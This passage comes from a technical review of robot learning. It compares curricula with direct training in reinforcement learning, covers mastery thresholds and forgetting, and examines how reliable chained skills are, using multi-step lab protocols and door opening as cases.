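Bongard compared five variants. In the control, robots had legs throughout. In another, the body changed only between generations, while others included growth within a robot's lifetime. Populations whose robots grew legs while moving, and gradually lost the legless stage, evolved walking sooner than the control. The finished walkers from the growing populations were also more robust when disturbed.

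Populations whose bodies changed only between generations did worse than those whose bodies never changed. The changing bodies had also gone from simpler to more complex, so the order alone cannot explain the benefit. One plausible explanation is that a controller must handle many body shapes to keep working while the legs grow, which has an effect similar to domain randomization. A controller that has only operated a legless body may be so specialized for it that it fails when legs are added.

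This experiment comes closer than most to the report's central question because it tests robustness in the final, harder body. But the robustness may have come from changing the body rather than from starting with a simple one. Evolving a population of controllers is also different from training one robot, and the experiment took place in simulation, where a robot can grow legs without new hardware.

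Later researchers found that changing robots' bodies between generations can help. In *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale*, Fabien Benureau and Jun Tani evolved simulated robots whose bodies stayed fixed within each generation but became bigger, heavier and stronger over a few thousand generations. These robots evolved better ways of moving than robots that had adult bodies throughout. The result may differ from Bongard's because the bodies changed very little from one generation to the next, which gave the controllers time to adapt.

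Letting a robot's body grow during training does not always help it learn. *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* (Naya-Varela, Faiña and Duro, 2020), a study of learning in a four-legged walker, describes the published results as inconsistent. In some experiments a growing body gave no advantage, and in others the robots did worse than those that learned in the adult body from the start. A robot can learn habits in a young body that don't suit the adult one, much as infants who have just started walking can't rely on what they learned about slopes while crawling.

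Benureau and Tani also tested a body that changed without growing up. In *Morphological wobbling can help robots learn* (2022), they repeatedly raised and lowered properties of a simulated soft robot, such as its mass, size and motor strength, during the earlier part of training. The robot learned to move better than one with a fixed body. Large, rapid changes that continued for much of the training worked best, and they made the program explore a wider range of possible movements. The robot therefore benefited from variety without any progression from simple to complex.

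## Reinforcement learning with and without a task order

Most developmental projects did not compare training with and without a curriculum. This comparison is easier in simulation, where researchers can train the same robot on the same hard task both ways. Reinforcement learning researchers published several such experiments in 2025 and 2026.

The best-known early paper on curricula for neural networks is *Curriculum Learning*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2009. In one experiment, networks had to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Networks that began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less, made fewer errors in the end than networks that saw all the shapes together from the start.

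In 2021 Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tested the idea on a much larger scale in *When Do Curricula Work?* They trained thousands of image classifiers on examples sorted from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random. On standard image collections, the order made almost no difference to final accuracy. But starting with easy examples helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

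Starting with easy tasks may help robots more than it helps image classifiers. A classifier receives the correct label for every training picture, however hard, while a robot that always fails gets no reward to learn from.

A curriculum could help a robot learn faster, reach a higher final success rate, or become more robust. An experiment that shows one of these benefits doesn't necessarily show the others.

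### How a modern curriculum runs

The usual curriculum for legged robots is a set of terrains at several levels of difficulty. Many simulated copies of the robot practise at once and share one policy. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each copy moves to harder or easier terrain independently, depending on how well it performs. The policy therefore trains on a mixture of levels, which shifts towards harder terrain as the robot improves.

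*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) gives a typical promotion rule. A copy moves up a level if it reaches its goal and the robot's recent success rate is above 50%. It moves down if it ends farther from the goal than the average starting distance of four metres. A copy that passes the top level restarts at a random level, so training continues to include easy terrain.

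Engineers can make other things harder too. In the same curriculum, over the first fifth of training, sensor noise rises from zero to its maximum and the robot's starting direction changes from facing the goal to facing any direction.

Another option is to help the robot and then gradually withdraw the help. In *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged robot to get up after a fall while an outside force assisted it. The robot's reward dropped sharply each time they reduced the force, then recovered. By the end, the robot got up unaided in 0.7 seconds on average. They did not train a robot without the force, so it is unclear how much it helped.

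Some promotion rules combine several conditions. The robot in *S2M-Trek* (2026) has wheels on its legs and learns to carry a growing number of balls on a plate. It gets another ball only when it meets six conditions at once, including how far the balls stay from the edge and how closely the robot follows the commanded speed. The conditions loosen as the number of balls rises, because the robot inevitably loses some precision when the plate is full.

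In all these examples, the designer decides in advance what counts as harder. Some newer methods let a program choose the tasks instead.

### Comparing a curriculum with direct training

A robot can improve a great deal during a curriculum for reasons other than the order of the tasks. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, Spraggett (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to kick a ball. It first learned to kick hard without falling, but its aim was poor and its progress stalled. Spraggett then continued training with penalties for kicks in the wrong direction. Accuracy, measured over ten attempts, rose from 20% to 90%, while kick speed fell from 1.5 to 1.3 metres per second.

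The second stage changed the reward as well as the task, so the new penalties alone could explain the better aim. To test whether the order mattered, Spraggett would have needed to train another robot with those penalties from the start. The trained robot also fell in two of ten attempts, compared with none for the older hand-programmed kick. The skills did not transfer to a physical robot.

Other experiments do include a robot trained directly on the final task. *Towards Senior-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot dog that had to raise a front paw. When trained directly on this task, the dog never learned to balance on three legs. With a curriculum that began with standing steadily, it kept its body within about six millimetres of the target height.

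*Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) also reports a large benefit from a program that picks training routes from a map of irregular ground to match the robot's current ability. The program improved the success rate by 56.3% over direct training and, on the hardest terrain, by 18.5% over a handmade curriculum.

But the benefit can also be small. In *REBot* (2025), a four-legged robot first learned to dodge obstacles that appeared suddenly in different places, then obstacles that approached from different directions. Skipping the first stage lowered its success rate by only about 5%. This fits the exploration argument, since a curriculum helps most when a robot that starts on the full task almost never succeeds.

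In *GACL*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison using two simulated robots. One drove through narrow, cluttered spaces, and the other walked on four legs over rough ground beneath low obstacles. GACL uses a teacher program to set tasks. The teacher earns a reward when a second learner, trained in the same way as the robot, does better than the robot on a task, so it gains little from tasks that both learners fail or both do easily. Some training tasks come instead from a sample of the environments the robot will eventually face.

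| Training method | Success, driving | Success, walking |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Fixed curriculum designed by experts | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| CLUTR, an earlier automatic curriculum | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| GACL | 81.9% | 79.2% |
| GACL without the sampled environments | 76.4% | 74.1% |

The experts' curriculum made a difference of less than two points, well within the spread of the results. GACL did clearly better, but it lost most of its advantage when Wang and colleagues removed the sampled environments. In the driving task, it then did hardly better than no curriculum. Practice in environments like the final ones therefore seems to have been essential.

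Adapting task difficulty to the robot's performance also helped. When Wang and colleagues replaced the teacher's record of that performance with random numbers, success fell by three to four points. With the full method, the teacher started at a moderate difficulty, made the tasks easier when the robot struggled, and made them harder once it improved.

### Is it the order or the easy practice?

When a curriculum beats direct training, it may do so only because it includes some easy tasks. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) tests this by comparing curricula with random mixtures of difficulty levels on five simulated four-legged robots. When the test terrain was fairly easy and resembled the training terrain, a method that included easy levels was among the best for every robot, whether it chose levels at random or to suit the robot's progress.

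An ordinary terrain curriculum was still the most consistent method. It was in the leading group in 13 of 20 tests, more than any other method, but in none of the four tests on Boston Dynamics' Spot. On unfamiliar kinds of terrain, the best method depended on the robot. A terrain curriculum is therefore a sensible default for engineers who cannot compare methods, but much of its benefit may come from the easy levels themselves rather than from when they appear in training.

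*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) tests the effect of sorting training environments from simple to complex. Its baseline is 30 random sequences of six environments each. Sorting them raised the average success rate from 10% to 13% when training was short. A purpose-built curriculum, also with six environments, reached 100%. Both the curriculum and the sorted sequences went from simple to complex, so that order cannot explain the difference. The choice of environments seems to have mattered far more.

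*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tests the effect of order even more directly by reversing it, using language models that learn to solve logic problems. Training from easy to hard gave better results on hard problems, and training from hard to easy gave better results on easy ones. Neither order did as well overall as mixing all the difficulties throughout training. A language model can probably solve some hard problems before this training begins, so the result is more relevant to pretrained robots than to robots trained from scratch.

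A video-game experiment seems to show a much larger effect. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) divides the game's first level into six segments and rearranges them. A program trained on the original level won 94.7% of its games, compared with 48.5% for a program trained on the reversed level. But the program played the segments in order within every game, so a hard segment at the beginning could keep it from practising the later ones. In four of the ten training runs on the reversed level, it ended up winning fewer than one game in ten.

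Random arrangements did nearly as well as the original, with an average of 89.0%, but took about 4,100 games instead of 3,500 to reach an 80% win rate. In this game, a very bad order can stop learning, but a good order has only a fairly modest advantage over an arbitrary one.

Yan and Ye (2026) report the largest gains in any of these experiments in *Tree Learning*. They taught a simulated Unitree humanoid to walk, then used copies of the walking network as starting points for other skills, such as running and squatting. Jumping started from the squatting network. For comparison, they trained a single network on six skills at once, with the same total of ten million simulation steps. Tree Learning earned rewards of 990 for jumping and 6,138 for running, while the single network earned 99 and 609.

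These differences are large, but they don't show that learning to walk first caused them. Tree Learning gave each skill its own network, while the other robot had to fit all six skills into one. Training a shared network on one skill can make it worse at another. Yan and Ye could have separated the effect of task order from the effect of separate networks by also training six networks from scratch, one per skill. Without that comparison, their experiment is mainly evidence for keeping the skills in separate networks.

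### Training for disturbances

Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, ran the most demanding test of whether gradual training makes a robot more robust. They varied seven conditions for a simulated four-legged robot: its motors, weight, centre of mass, inertia, starting pose, contact with the ground, and exposure to pushes. The limits were extreme; for example, the robot's weight could range from 0.4 to 5 times normal.

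The program widened the range of one condition at a time. If the policy succeeded, the program saved it and continued. If the policy failed, the program restored the last saved version and tried a smaller increase or a different condition. The policy failed at one range of motor settings after about 4,500 rounds of training, but after intermediate steps it worked on a substantially wider range.

For the final test, Bai and colleagues changed all seven conditions at once, beyond realistic levels. A robot trained with gradually wider ranges for four conditions (motors, weight, pushes and centre of mass) succeeded in 36.8% of attempts. An older method that also adjusts the training conditions automatically succeeded in 14.7%. A policy trained on the full ranges from the start learned very little because its attempts kept failing early. A version of the curriculum that could not return to a saved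 policy also did badly.

This is the clearest evidence that gradual training can produce robustness that direct training does not. However, it only shows the effect of gradually making one task, walking, more difficult, not of moving from a simple task to a different, more complex one. More variety did not always help. A robot that trained on all seven conditions succeeded in only 28.1% of attempts at the final test, although it did better when only the starting pose, ground contact or inertia changed.

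Bai and colleagues also tested whether separate skills would combine. They trained expert policies that each specialised in one condition and could handle a wider range of it than the policy trained on all seven. They then trained one network to copy the experts. It succeeded in only 16.5% of attempts when all the conditions changed together, which suggests that robustness to several simple disturbances may not combine into robustness to all of them at once. But the network also did poorly on single disturbances, succeeding in 26.4% of attempts with pushes, so much of the loss may have come from the copying.

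On a physical robot, the HORIZON policy walked with locked knees, 15-centimetre leg extensions and swinging iron weights. A policy trained under near-normal conditions could not walk forward on the extended legs. Because that policy had never trained on such wide variations, the trials show that the extra variety helps but do not test whether introducing it gradually helps.

Among curricula that already work, the choice seems to matter less. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) compares several on a four-legged robot, with and without sensor errors. The new method beat the next-best curriculum in every condition, but by at most 1.4 percentage points. Even so, its largest gain without sensor errors was a drop in failures from 6.2% to 4.8%, which would be useful on a long job.

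Robustness and fast learning may also require different kinds of practice. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker first on randomly varied environments, then on those where it could still improve. The random phase gave it broader experience, and the focused phase made learning more efficient. In simulation, efficiency often matters less than robustness. Spraggett's robot learned to kick in 49 minutes on a single computer, so halving that time would save little, though it would matter much more on a physical robot.

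### When to move on

The mastery thresholds in these experiments are often modest, although people who argue for mastery usually have a demanding one in mind. *SCALAR* (2026) varied the threshold from 10% to 50% for a program that learns chains of skills in a computer game. Final results were about the same in three of the four tasks. A low threshold left the earlier skills less polished but gave the program more time to explore the last skill, which was the main obstacle.

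In the fourth task, killing eight orcs, every increase in the threshold improved the result, and the 50% threshold led to about 30% success. This fits the earlier calculation that extra practice on a skill is worthwhile when its failures hold back later learning. The experiment did not test thresholds above 50%, so it does not show whether a program should reach 95% or 99% before moving on. *ACDC* (2026), which trains simulated robots to handle objects, reports stable results over a wide range of thresholds.

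A robot can pass a promotion test without having learned the skill if the test uses a badly chosen measure. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a humanoid that was supposed to stand on one leg and lift the other. The test averaged the error over all the joints and the whole movement. The robot passed even though the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the test covers ten joints and the hip is 59 degrees off for 30% of the movement. The hip then adds only

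59 × 0.3 ÷ 10 ≈ 1.8 degrees

to the average. If the limit is about 14 degrees, a robot that performs well at its other joints passes easily. Adding a rule against falling did not help, because a robot that keeps both feet on the floor never falls. Raising the pass mark might eventually catch the problem, but measuring the hip separately would be much better.

HORIZON uses a more informative test. The policy must complete at least 85% of a full attempt under the new conditions, follow its movement commands accurately, and perform nearly as well as before under the conditions it had already mastered. Bai and colleagues looked back at about 1,500 training phases to see which policies went on to improve. Of the policies that passed every part of the test, 86% made further progress over the next three phases, compared with 56% of those that coped with the new conditions but had got worse at the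 old ones.

The policies that had got worse at the old skill stayed upright slightly longer under the new conditions, so a test of current performance alone would have rated them at least as highly as the policies that kept it. These records cannot prove that keeping the old skill caused the later progress, but they suggest that a mastery test should check earlier skills as well as the newest one.

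### Forgetting and early habits

A neural network can forget a skill because it uses the same internal settings for many skills. Training that adjusts those settings for a steep staircase may also change how the robot walks on a flat floor. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) cites Bell and Lawrence, who found that reordering the same tasks could significantly change how much a network forgets.

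The usual remedy is to keep practising the old tasks. In the logic experiment, the researchers devoted 20% of the later training to problems from earlier stages. This helped mainly with the earlier or easier problems and less with the hard ones. *FCTS* (2026) uses the same remedy for a legged robot that learns to cross obstacles. A language model designs new terrain based on where the robot failed, and the robot continues to practise on terrain from earlier in its training.

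Tree Learning avoids forgetting by storing each skill in a separate network, so training the robot to run cannot change the network it uses to walk. The disadvantage is that later training cannot improve the older skill either, whereas practice with head movements improved the iCub's eye movements. The robot also needs a way to choose the right network at each moment.

A curriculum can also fail because the robot retains an early lesson too strongly. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI coding agents that wrote and revised programs for simulated robots. In the curriculum, an agent first received the exact position and shape of every object from the simulator, then had to work from camera images and depth measurements, as a real robot would. Other agents used the cameras throughout.

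| Task | Exact information first | Cameras throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Threading | 86% | 2% |
| Mug cleanup | 93% | 77% |
| Coffee | 76% | 64% |
| USB-C insertion | 31% | 16% |
| Gear meshing | 33% | 40% |
| Kitchen | 33% | 62% |
| Tool hanging | 16% | 63% |

Average success was 52% with the curriculum and 46% without it, but the whole advantage came from threading. On the other six tasks, success averaged 47% with the curriculum and 54% without it. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

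In the kitchen task, the agent developed a grasp that needed more precision than the cameras could provide. The agents also tended to patch their early programs instead of reorganising them. Their programs used an average of 12.0 skills at the end of the first stage and 12.7 at the end of the second, compared with 16.1 for programs written with cameras throughout. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's settings instead of editing a program, so it may not preserve early choices in the same way. But simulated robots that learned to walk while their bodies grew have sometimes had a similar problem.

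Tool hanging also shows the risk of moving an agent to the next stage on a fixed schedule. The agent switched to the cameras after five rounds of revision, although it succeeded less than 10% of the time even with exact information. A mastery threshold would have kept it in the first stage, but more time there might not have helped. Agents that started with the cameras did much better, so the supposedly easier first stage may have been a worse way to start.

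## Measured reliability of chained skills

A robot can pass every test in its curriculum and still fail when it has to use its skills one after another. The product rule predicts how often this happens if the steps are independent. Several groups tested that prediction in 2026 by measuring the same skills separately and in a chain. Some chains did about as well as predicted, while others did far worse.

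### A laboratory robot that matched the prediction

In *BioAgent*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot to carry out two biology protocols. In the 20-step protocol, the robot adds liquid to a culture plate and puts the plate in an incubator. In the 31-step protocol, it takes a plate out and washes it. Together the protocols use 25 different skills, such as attaching a pipette tip.

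Zhang and colleagues tested each skill 50 times from the same set conditions, without letting the robot recover from mistakes. It failed in 39 of the 1,250 trials, so its average success rate was 96.9%. At that rate, independent steps would lead to success in 53% of runs of the first protocol and 38% of runs of the second. Zhang and colleagues then ran the whole protocols in two separate experiments:

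| | 20 steps | 31 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the average skill | 53% | 38% |
| No recovery, 50 runs | 54% | 40% |
| No recovery, 40 runs | 50% | 35% |
| With recovery, 50 runs | 66% | 58% |
| With recovery, 40 runs | 65% | 53% |

The prediction from the individual skill tests closely matches the results of the runs that did not allow recovery. This is the fair comparison, because the skill tests did not allow recovery either. The runs that did allow it, such as those with 26 and 21 successes out of 40, make the chain look more reliable than the skill tests predict.

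When a step fails, the robot either retries it or first restores the conditions the step needs. If a cap is still loose, for example, the robot tightens it again, repositioning the tube first if it has shifted. In the 40-run experiment, retrying alone raised the number of successes from 20 to 22 on the first protocol and from 14 to 19 on the second. Restoring the right conditions as well raised them to 26 and 21. Recovery had about the same effect as cutting the failure rate per step from 3.1% to 2%. Recovery cannot fix every failure, because repeating a half-finished transfer of liquid may spoil the experiment. In four of the recovery runs, the robot completed every step but still failed the final checks.

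The close match is surprising, since skills tested from tidy starting conditions often do worse in a chain. The skills probably matched because Zhang and colleagues revised them to work together. Once a skill worked in 60% of practice trials, they ran it in sequence with the others, checked whether each step left things ready for the next, and revised whatever did not fit. This took two rounds for the first protocol and three for the second, which also required changes to two skills from the first. The modest 60% threshold was probably enough because they then tested the whole sequence, but they did not try the protocols without that test, so its effect is unknown.

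The failures were also concentrated in a few skills, which the average doesn't show. Seventeen skills never failed, including picking up the plate and opening the incubator door. Five skills accounted for 33 of the 39 failures: replacing the plate's lid, attaching a pipette tip, returning a tube, positioning a tube for recapping, and tightening its cap. If the first protocol uses each of these five once, as its description suggests, their success rates alone multiply to 49%. Perfecting the two recapping skills would raise that to 70%, while more practice opening the incubator door would add almost nothing.

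*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes another chain whose skills stayed reliable when combined. Within the chain, reaching, grasping and lifting an object succeeded 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the time, all within three percentage points of their separate results. The whole chain succeeded 86% of the time. A single policy trained on the whole task averaged 91%, but it needed about 292,000 training steps instead of 195,000, and in one of 15 training runs it never learned the task.

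### What one skill leaves for the next

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines the ten worst three-skill chains from a set of simulated household tasks. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on their own, so three in a row would be expected to succeed about 49% of the time. The robot completed the first skill in 88.5% of runs, the first two in 34.3%, and all three in only 7.6%. These are extreme cases, but across the full set, success after one handover was still about 45% below the expected rate on average.

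In a typical chain, the robot opens a drawer and then puts a bowl on a plate. It learned the bowl skill with the drawer closed, and it may stall when it sees the drawer open. To find out which changes mattered, Wagh and colleagues waited until the robot stalled, then used the simulator to put parts of the scene back as they had been in training:

| What the simulator restored | Full chains completed |
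|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Robot arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and objects left by earlier skills | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

Restoring everything brought success back to roughly what the product rule predicts. The extra attempt the robot got after each restoration doesn't explain the gain alone. When the robot returned its arm to the starting position and tried again without tidying the scene, it completed only 12.9% of chains. In another test, keeping the best of eight attempts raised success from 35% to 100% when the scene started tidy, but success stayed at zero when the robot started from the states that earlier skills had produced.

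Wagh and colleagues then trained a separate skill to tidy the scene, which raised success from 7.6% to 26.5%. Tidying helps only when it undoes a side effect of an earlier skill. For example, if the next task is to put the bowl in the drawer, closing the drawer first makes things worse.

They also tried to make the original skills more robust by training them on 581 demonstrations that began from handover states. This helped only slightly, and ten times as many demonstrations did no better. A basic skill needs to handle the states that earlier skills leave behind, but training it on examples of those states may not be enough.

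Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, found a similar gap in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities. Starting from moments in successful demonstrations, their robot opened doors in all seven attempts and picked up objects in 28 of 29. Across all the skills they tested, it succeeded 87% of the time. At that rate, a robot that stopped at its first failure would get, on average, 44% of the way through a 12-step plan. On the three tasks with 12-step plans, their robot averaged 22%, 8% and 0%, even though it could retry and change its plan.

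Part of the problem is deciding when a skill has finished. If the robot stops walking as soon as it sees a can, the can may still be out of reach. Opening a door can also move the next object out of view. Rui and colleagues made the check for the end of walking stricter by requiring the object to be within arm's reach. The robot then completed the radio task, but most failures remained. These usually happened because the robot failed to get into a suitable position from where the previous skill had left it, not because the check had let it move on too soon.

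### Starting in the wrong position

*ManiUnit* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the robot's own starting position. It tested 21 kinds of skill in simulation, first from the exact starting states of training demonstrations, then with either the robot's base or its joints moved. The base moved about 10 centimetres. The joint changes were larger, typically turning the most affected joint about 52 degrees.

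These are the results for one of the two policies they tested on the full set:

| Skill | Original start | Base moved | Joints moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 81.7% | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| Pick up an object | 65.0% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Place an object | 90.0% | 68.3% | 38.3% |
| Light a fire | 95.0% | 75.0% | 5.0% |
| Release an object | 100.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| Average of all 21 | 63.5% | 51.3% | 28.2% |

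A door test that varied only where the robot stood would not have revealed the weakness. But Wei and colleagues chose these changes themselves and did not measure how far earlier skills usually move the robot, so the 52-degree change may be harsher than what occurs in an ordinary handover between skills.

Resetting the arm made little difference in the experiment by Wagh and colleagues, but their robot already returned its arm to a standard position between skills, so the two results are compatible. Engineers can often remove this source of trouble by resetting the arm, but the kitchen is harder to reset.

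Pretraining on data from many robots may also help. On a smaller set of tests, a policy pretrained this way kept about two-thirds of its success when the joints moved, while three policies with no pretraining in how to move a robot kept between 22% and 38%. Those three also differed in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

Wei and colleagues also compared two ways of training the same pretrained model for two household activities. One policy learned from complete demonstrations, and the other from short segments, each with its own instruction. When the joints moved, the segment-trained policy succeeded in 76% of skill tests, compared with 32% for the policy trained on complete demonstrations. A system that used both policies completed the full activities 18% of the time, compared with 4% for the policy trained on complete demonstrations alone. These results support practising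 the parts of a task separately, but they don't support practising the parts before the whole, because neither policy was trained in that order.

### A good grasp for the wrong purpose

A robot can pick something up successfully but hold it in a way that makes a later step impossible, as in Agia's hook example. In *ManiSkillFormer*, Yu, Dabhi and colleagues (2026) gave a real two-armed robot an 11-step task. It had to put two Lego bricks in a cup and one in a bowl, pour the cup into a box, and then put the bowl in the box. People defined the outline of each skill, and a language model filled in details such as where to grip. The robot did not learn from demonstrations.

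The robot can pick up the cup by the rim from above or by its sides. Either grasp would pass a grasping test, but after a rim grasp the robot would collide with itself when it turned the cup to pour. The robot completed the whole task in one of ten runs when the language model planned each movement without considering later ones, and in five of ten when the model planned the movements of a skill together.

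More runs got through each step with joint planning, and the gap opened at steps seven to nine, where the robot grasps, moves and turns the cup. With only ten runs per method, the difference between one success and five could be luck, but the other results fit the same pattern. On two long tasks that involved only picking up and placing objects, both methods succeeded in six of ten runs on one and eight of ten on the other. In separate pouring tests, the success rate was 82% with joint planning and 59% without it.

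More practice at picking up cups would not solve this problem, because the rim grasp already works. The robot needs to choose a grasp that suits what it will do with the cup. Using one policy throughout does not remove every such difficulty. *UniCross* (2026) describes a single policy that grasps an object, moves it and then turns it in the hand, but the policy was still less successful at the last step of a sequence than when tested on that step alone.

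### Failures near the end

*AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a household robot following routes drawn on a photograph failed more often late in long tasks than early. In simulated homes, 17.3% of failures came in the first third of the task, 24.6% in the middle third and 58.1% in the last. If every step were equally risky, more failures would come early, because a run that has failed never reaches the later steps. The robot completed 46.7% of these tasks, so among runs that reached each third, its chance of failing rose from about 9% in the first to 40% in the last.

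Full-task completion fell from 74.6% on short tasks to 46.7% on long ones, even though the success rate for single steps stayed near 84% for short, medium and long tasks. A step counted as a success if the robot carried out the right command without an immediate failure, so a step could pass even if the robot drifted slightly to one side or turned a little too far. These small errors could add up until the robot was in the wrong place.

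The product rule is wrong here too, because it predicts too few successes. Long tasks have at least seven segments, so at a success rate of 84% per segment, the rule predicts that the robot will complete at most about 31% of them. The robot completed more than that because a failed step did not always end the task. For example, it could skip a blocked part of the route and continue.

Yang and colleagues inspected a sample of the failures and attributed about a fifth mainly to drift in the robot's movements, and more than half to misreading the scene or matching the drawing to the wrong place. The error bars are simulated, so small differences deserve little weight. The rise in failures towards the end is much larger, but the tasks were mostly driving and sweeping, so it may not apply to jobs that need more handling of objects.

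### Failures that do not build up

A robot can also fail because it loses track of what it was doing. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this in policies that learn by imitation. Many such policies predict a short run of movements and carry out several before taking a new observation. The usual explanation for this method's success is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound.

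Zeng and colleagues trained policies to attach a table leg in simulation. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they made several movements between observations, while those trained on demonstrations from a program that chose each movement from the current scene did best when they observed the scene after every movement. When the researchers made the program behave more like a person, with pauses and repeated attempts to line up the leg, policies trained on its demonstrations did better with less frequent observations.

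The policies received only the last two camera frames, so they had no record of how long a pause had lasted or how many times they had already lined up the leg. Some hovered over the leg, repeating a sensible movement without ever picking the leg up. Committing to several movements in a row helped them get past that point.

Reducing compounding errors, either by increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 or by training on corrections of the policies' own mistakes, only modestly reduced the benefit of looking less often, which suggests that these errors were not the main reason for it. They mattered more with only 100 demonstrations. Giving the policies a longer memory had a much larger effect and made frequent looking the best or nearly the best choice. Two tasks on real robots, tipping out a single pill and sliding paper into a small bag, showed the same pattern.

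These experiments concern how often a robot should look, so they don't measure what share of all failures comes from compounding errors. But a robot that can't remember its previous attempts can get stuck even if each movement is reasonable, as in the earlier button-pressing example.

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks. The robot fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on unseen versions of the tasks. It sometimes confused the start of a task with the end, because picking up a radio, for example, looks almost the same as putting it back. But in a sample of tasks, clumsy grasping and releasing caused the largest share of failures, about a third.

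One cause was that the training data contained no mistakes. When a person steering the robot failed at a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step, so the recording showed only the successful attempt. The trained robot therefore had almost no examples of opening its gripper and trying again after closing it on empty air, even though this is a simpler skill than grasping. Larchenko and colleagues added a rule that reopened the gripper when it had closed at an unexpected point, which roughly doubled success on selected tasks.

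Training on all 50 tasks also taught the robot to pick up fallen objects without a special rule, while versions trained on one task showed no recovery. The benefit of this transfer was limited, since the robot rarely reopened its gripper unaided and training on every task made it worse at some of them. Because the robot learned the 50 tasks together, the recovery came from the variety of tasks, not from mastering simple ones first.

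### How a chain hides what needs practice

Most of these experiments tested robots after training, but *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) examines how chaining affects learning. It describes an automated system that proposes changes to a robot's skills and tests whether they help. In one task, the robot has to clear a fridge shelf and put two condiments on it, which takes about 15 steps.

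Improving one step raises the success of the whole task by

chance of reaching the step × improvement in the step × chance of completing the rest

Suppose each of the 15 steps succeeds 80% of the time, and a change raises the tenth step's success rate to 90%. The robot reaches the tenth step in only 13% of runs, and when it passes that step, it completes the remaining five 33% of the time. The change therefore raises the success rate of the whole task by only about 0.4 percentage points, from 3.52% to 3.96%. Detecting an improvement that small would take thousands of runs.

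One improved grasp did better in direct comparisons, including on a task the system had not practiced, but the next five rounds produced no complete successes. The system also attributed each failure to the step where it appeared, so if the robot put an object down badly and then could not reach it, the system might spend many rounds trying to improve the reach.

The robot would get more attempts at the later steps if it started practice partway through the task, as in a reverse curriculum. But it would need to start from the untidy states that the earlier steps produce.

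## Door opening as a test of basic competence

Getting through a door takes a short chain of skills. The robot walks up to the door, releases the latch, swings the panel and moves its body through the gap, and each step determines where it stands for the next. *Introduction to Door Opening Type Classification Based on Human Demonstration* points out that a household robot needs to open doors to reach many of the places where it has work to do. Doors are therefore a natural choice for people who want robots to master something simple first.

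### How a robot gets through a door

The robot first has to find the handle, usually with cameras, and stop where its arm can reach it. A slightly misplaced last footstep shifts the whole arm, so a hand that repeats a memorised movement may miss. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, engineers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) solve this on their humanoid Alex by defining the hand's movements relative to the handle rather than the robot's body. The arm then compensates if the robot stops in slightly the wrong place.

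Next, the robot has to grip the handle and turn it. Benjie Holson explains that this takes a firm grasp and a hard twist, but that the hand tends to slip if it pulls hard in any direction other than along the door's arc.

The position of the hinge sets that arc. If the handle is a distance r from the hinge and the door has opened by an angle θ, the handle has moved

r sin θ towards the robot and r(1 − cos θ) sideways

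A door handle 80 centimetres from the hinge has moved only about 1 centimetre sideways when the door is open 10 degrees, but 23 centimetres at 45 degrees. A straight pull therefore works at first and then strains against the hinge. The robot may not know in advance how a door moves, so *Robust and Adaptive Door Operation with a Mobile Robot* (2019) proposes a method for inferring this from the door's motion as the robot tries to open it.

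The door's resistance also disturbs the robot's movement. In *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), a robot's hand strayed up to 8 centimetres from its intended path while opening a door. The error shrank as the controller learned how the door responded.

At 45 degrees the handle has also moved 57 centimetres towards the robot, so the robot usually has to move its wheels or feet while holding on. This is hardest on a pull door, because the robot stands in the path of the swing. *Diffusion Policy for Coordinated Control of a Nonholonomic Mobile Base* (2026) explains that a pull door with a damper, which resists the swing, requires the arm and base to work closely together, while an undamped push door does not.

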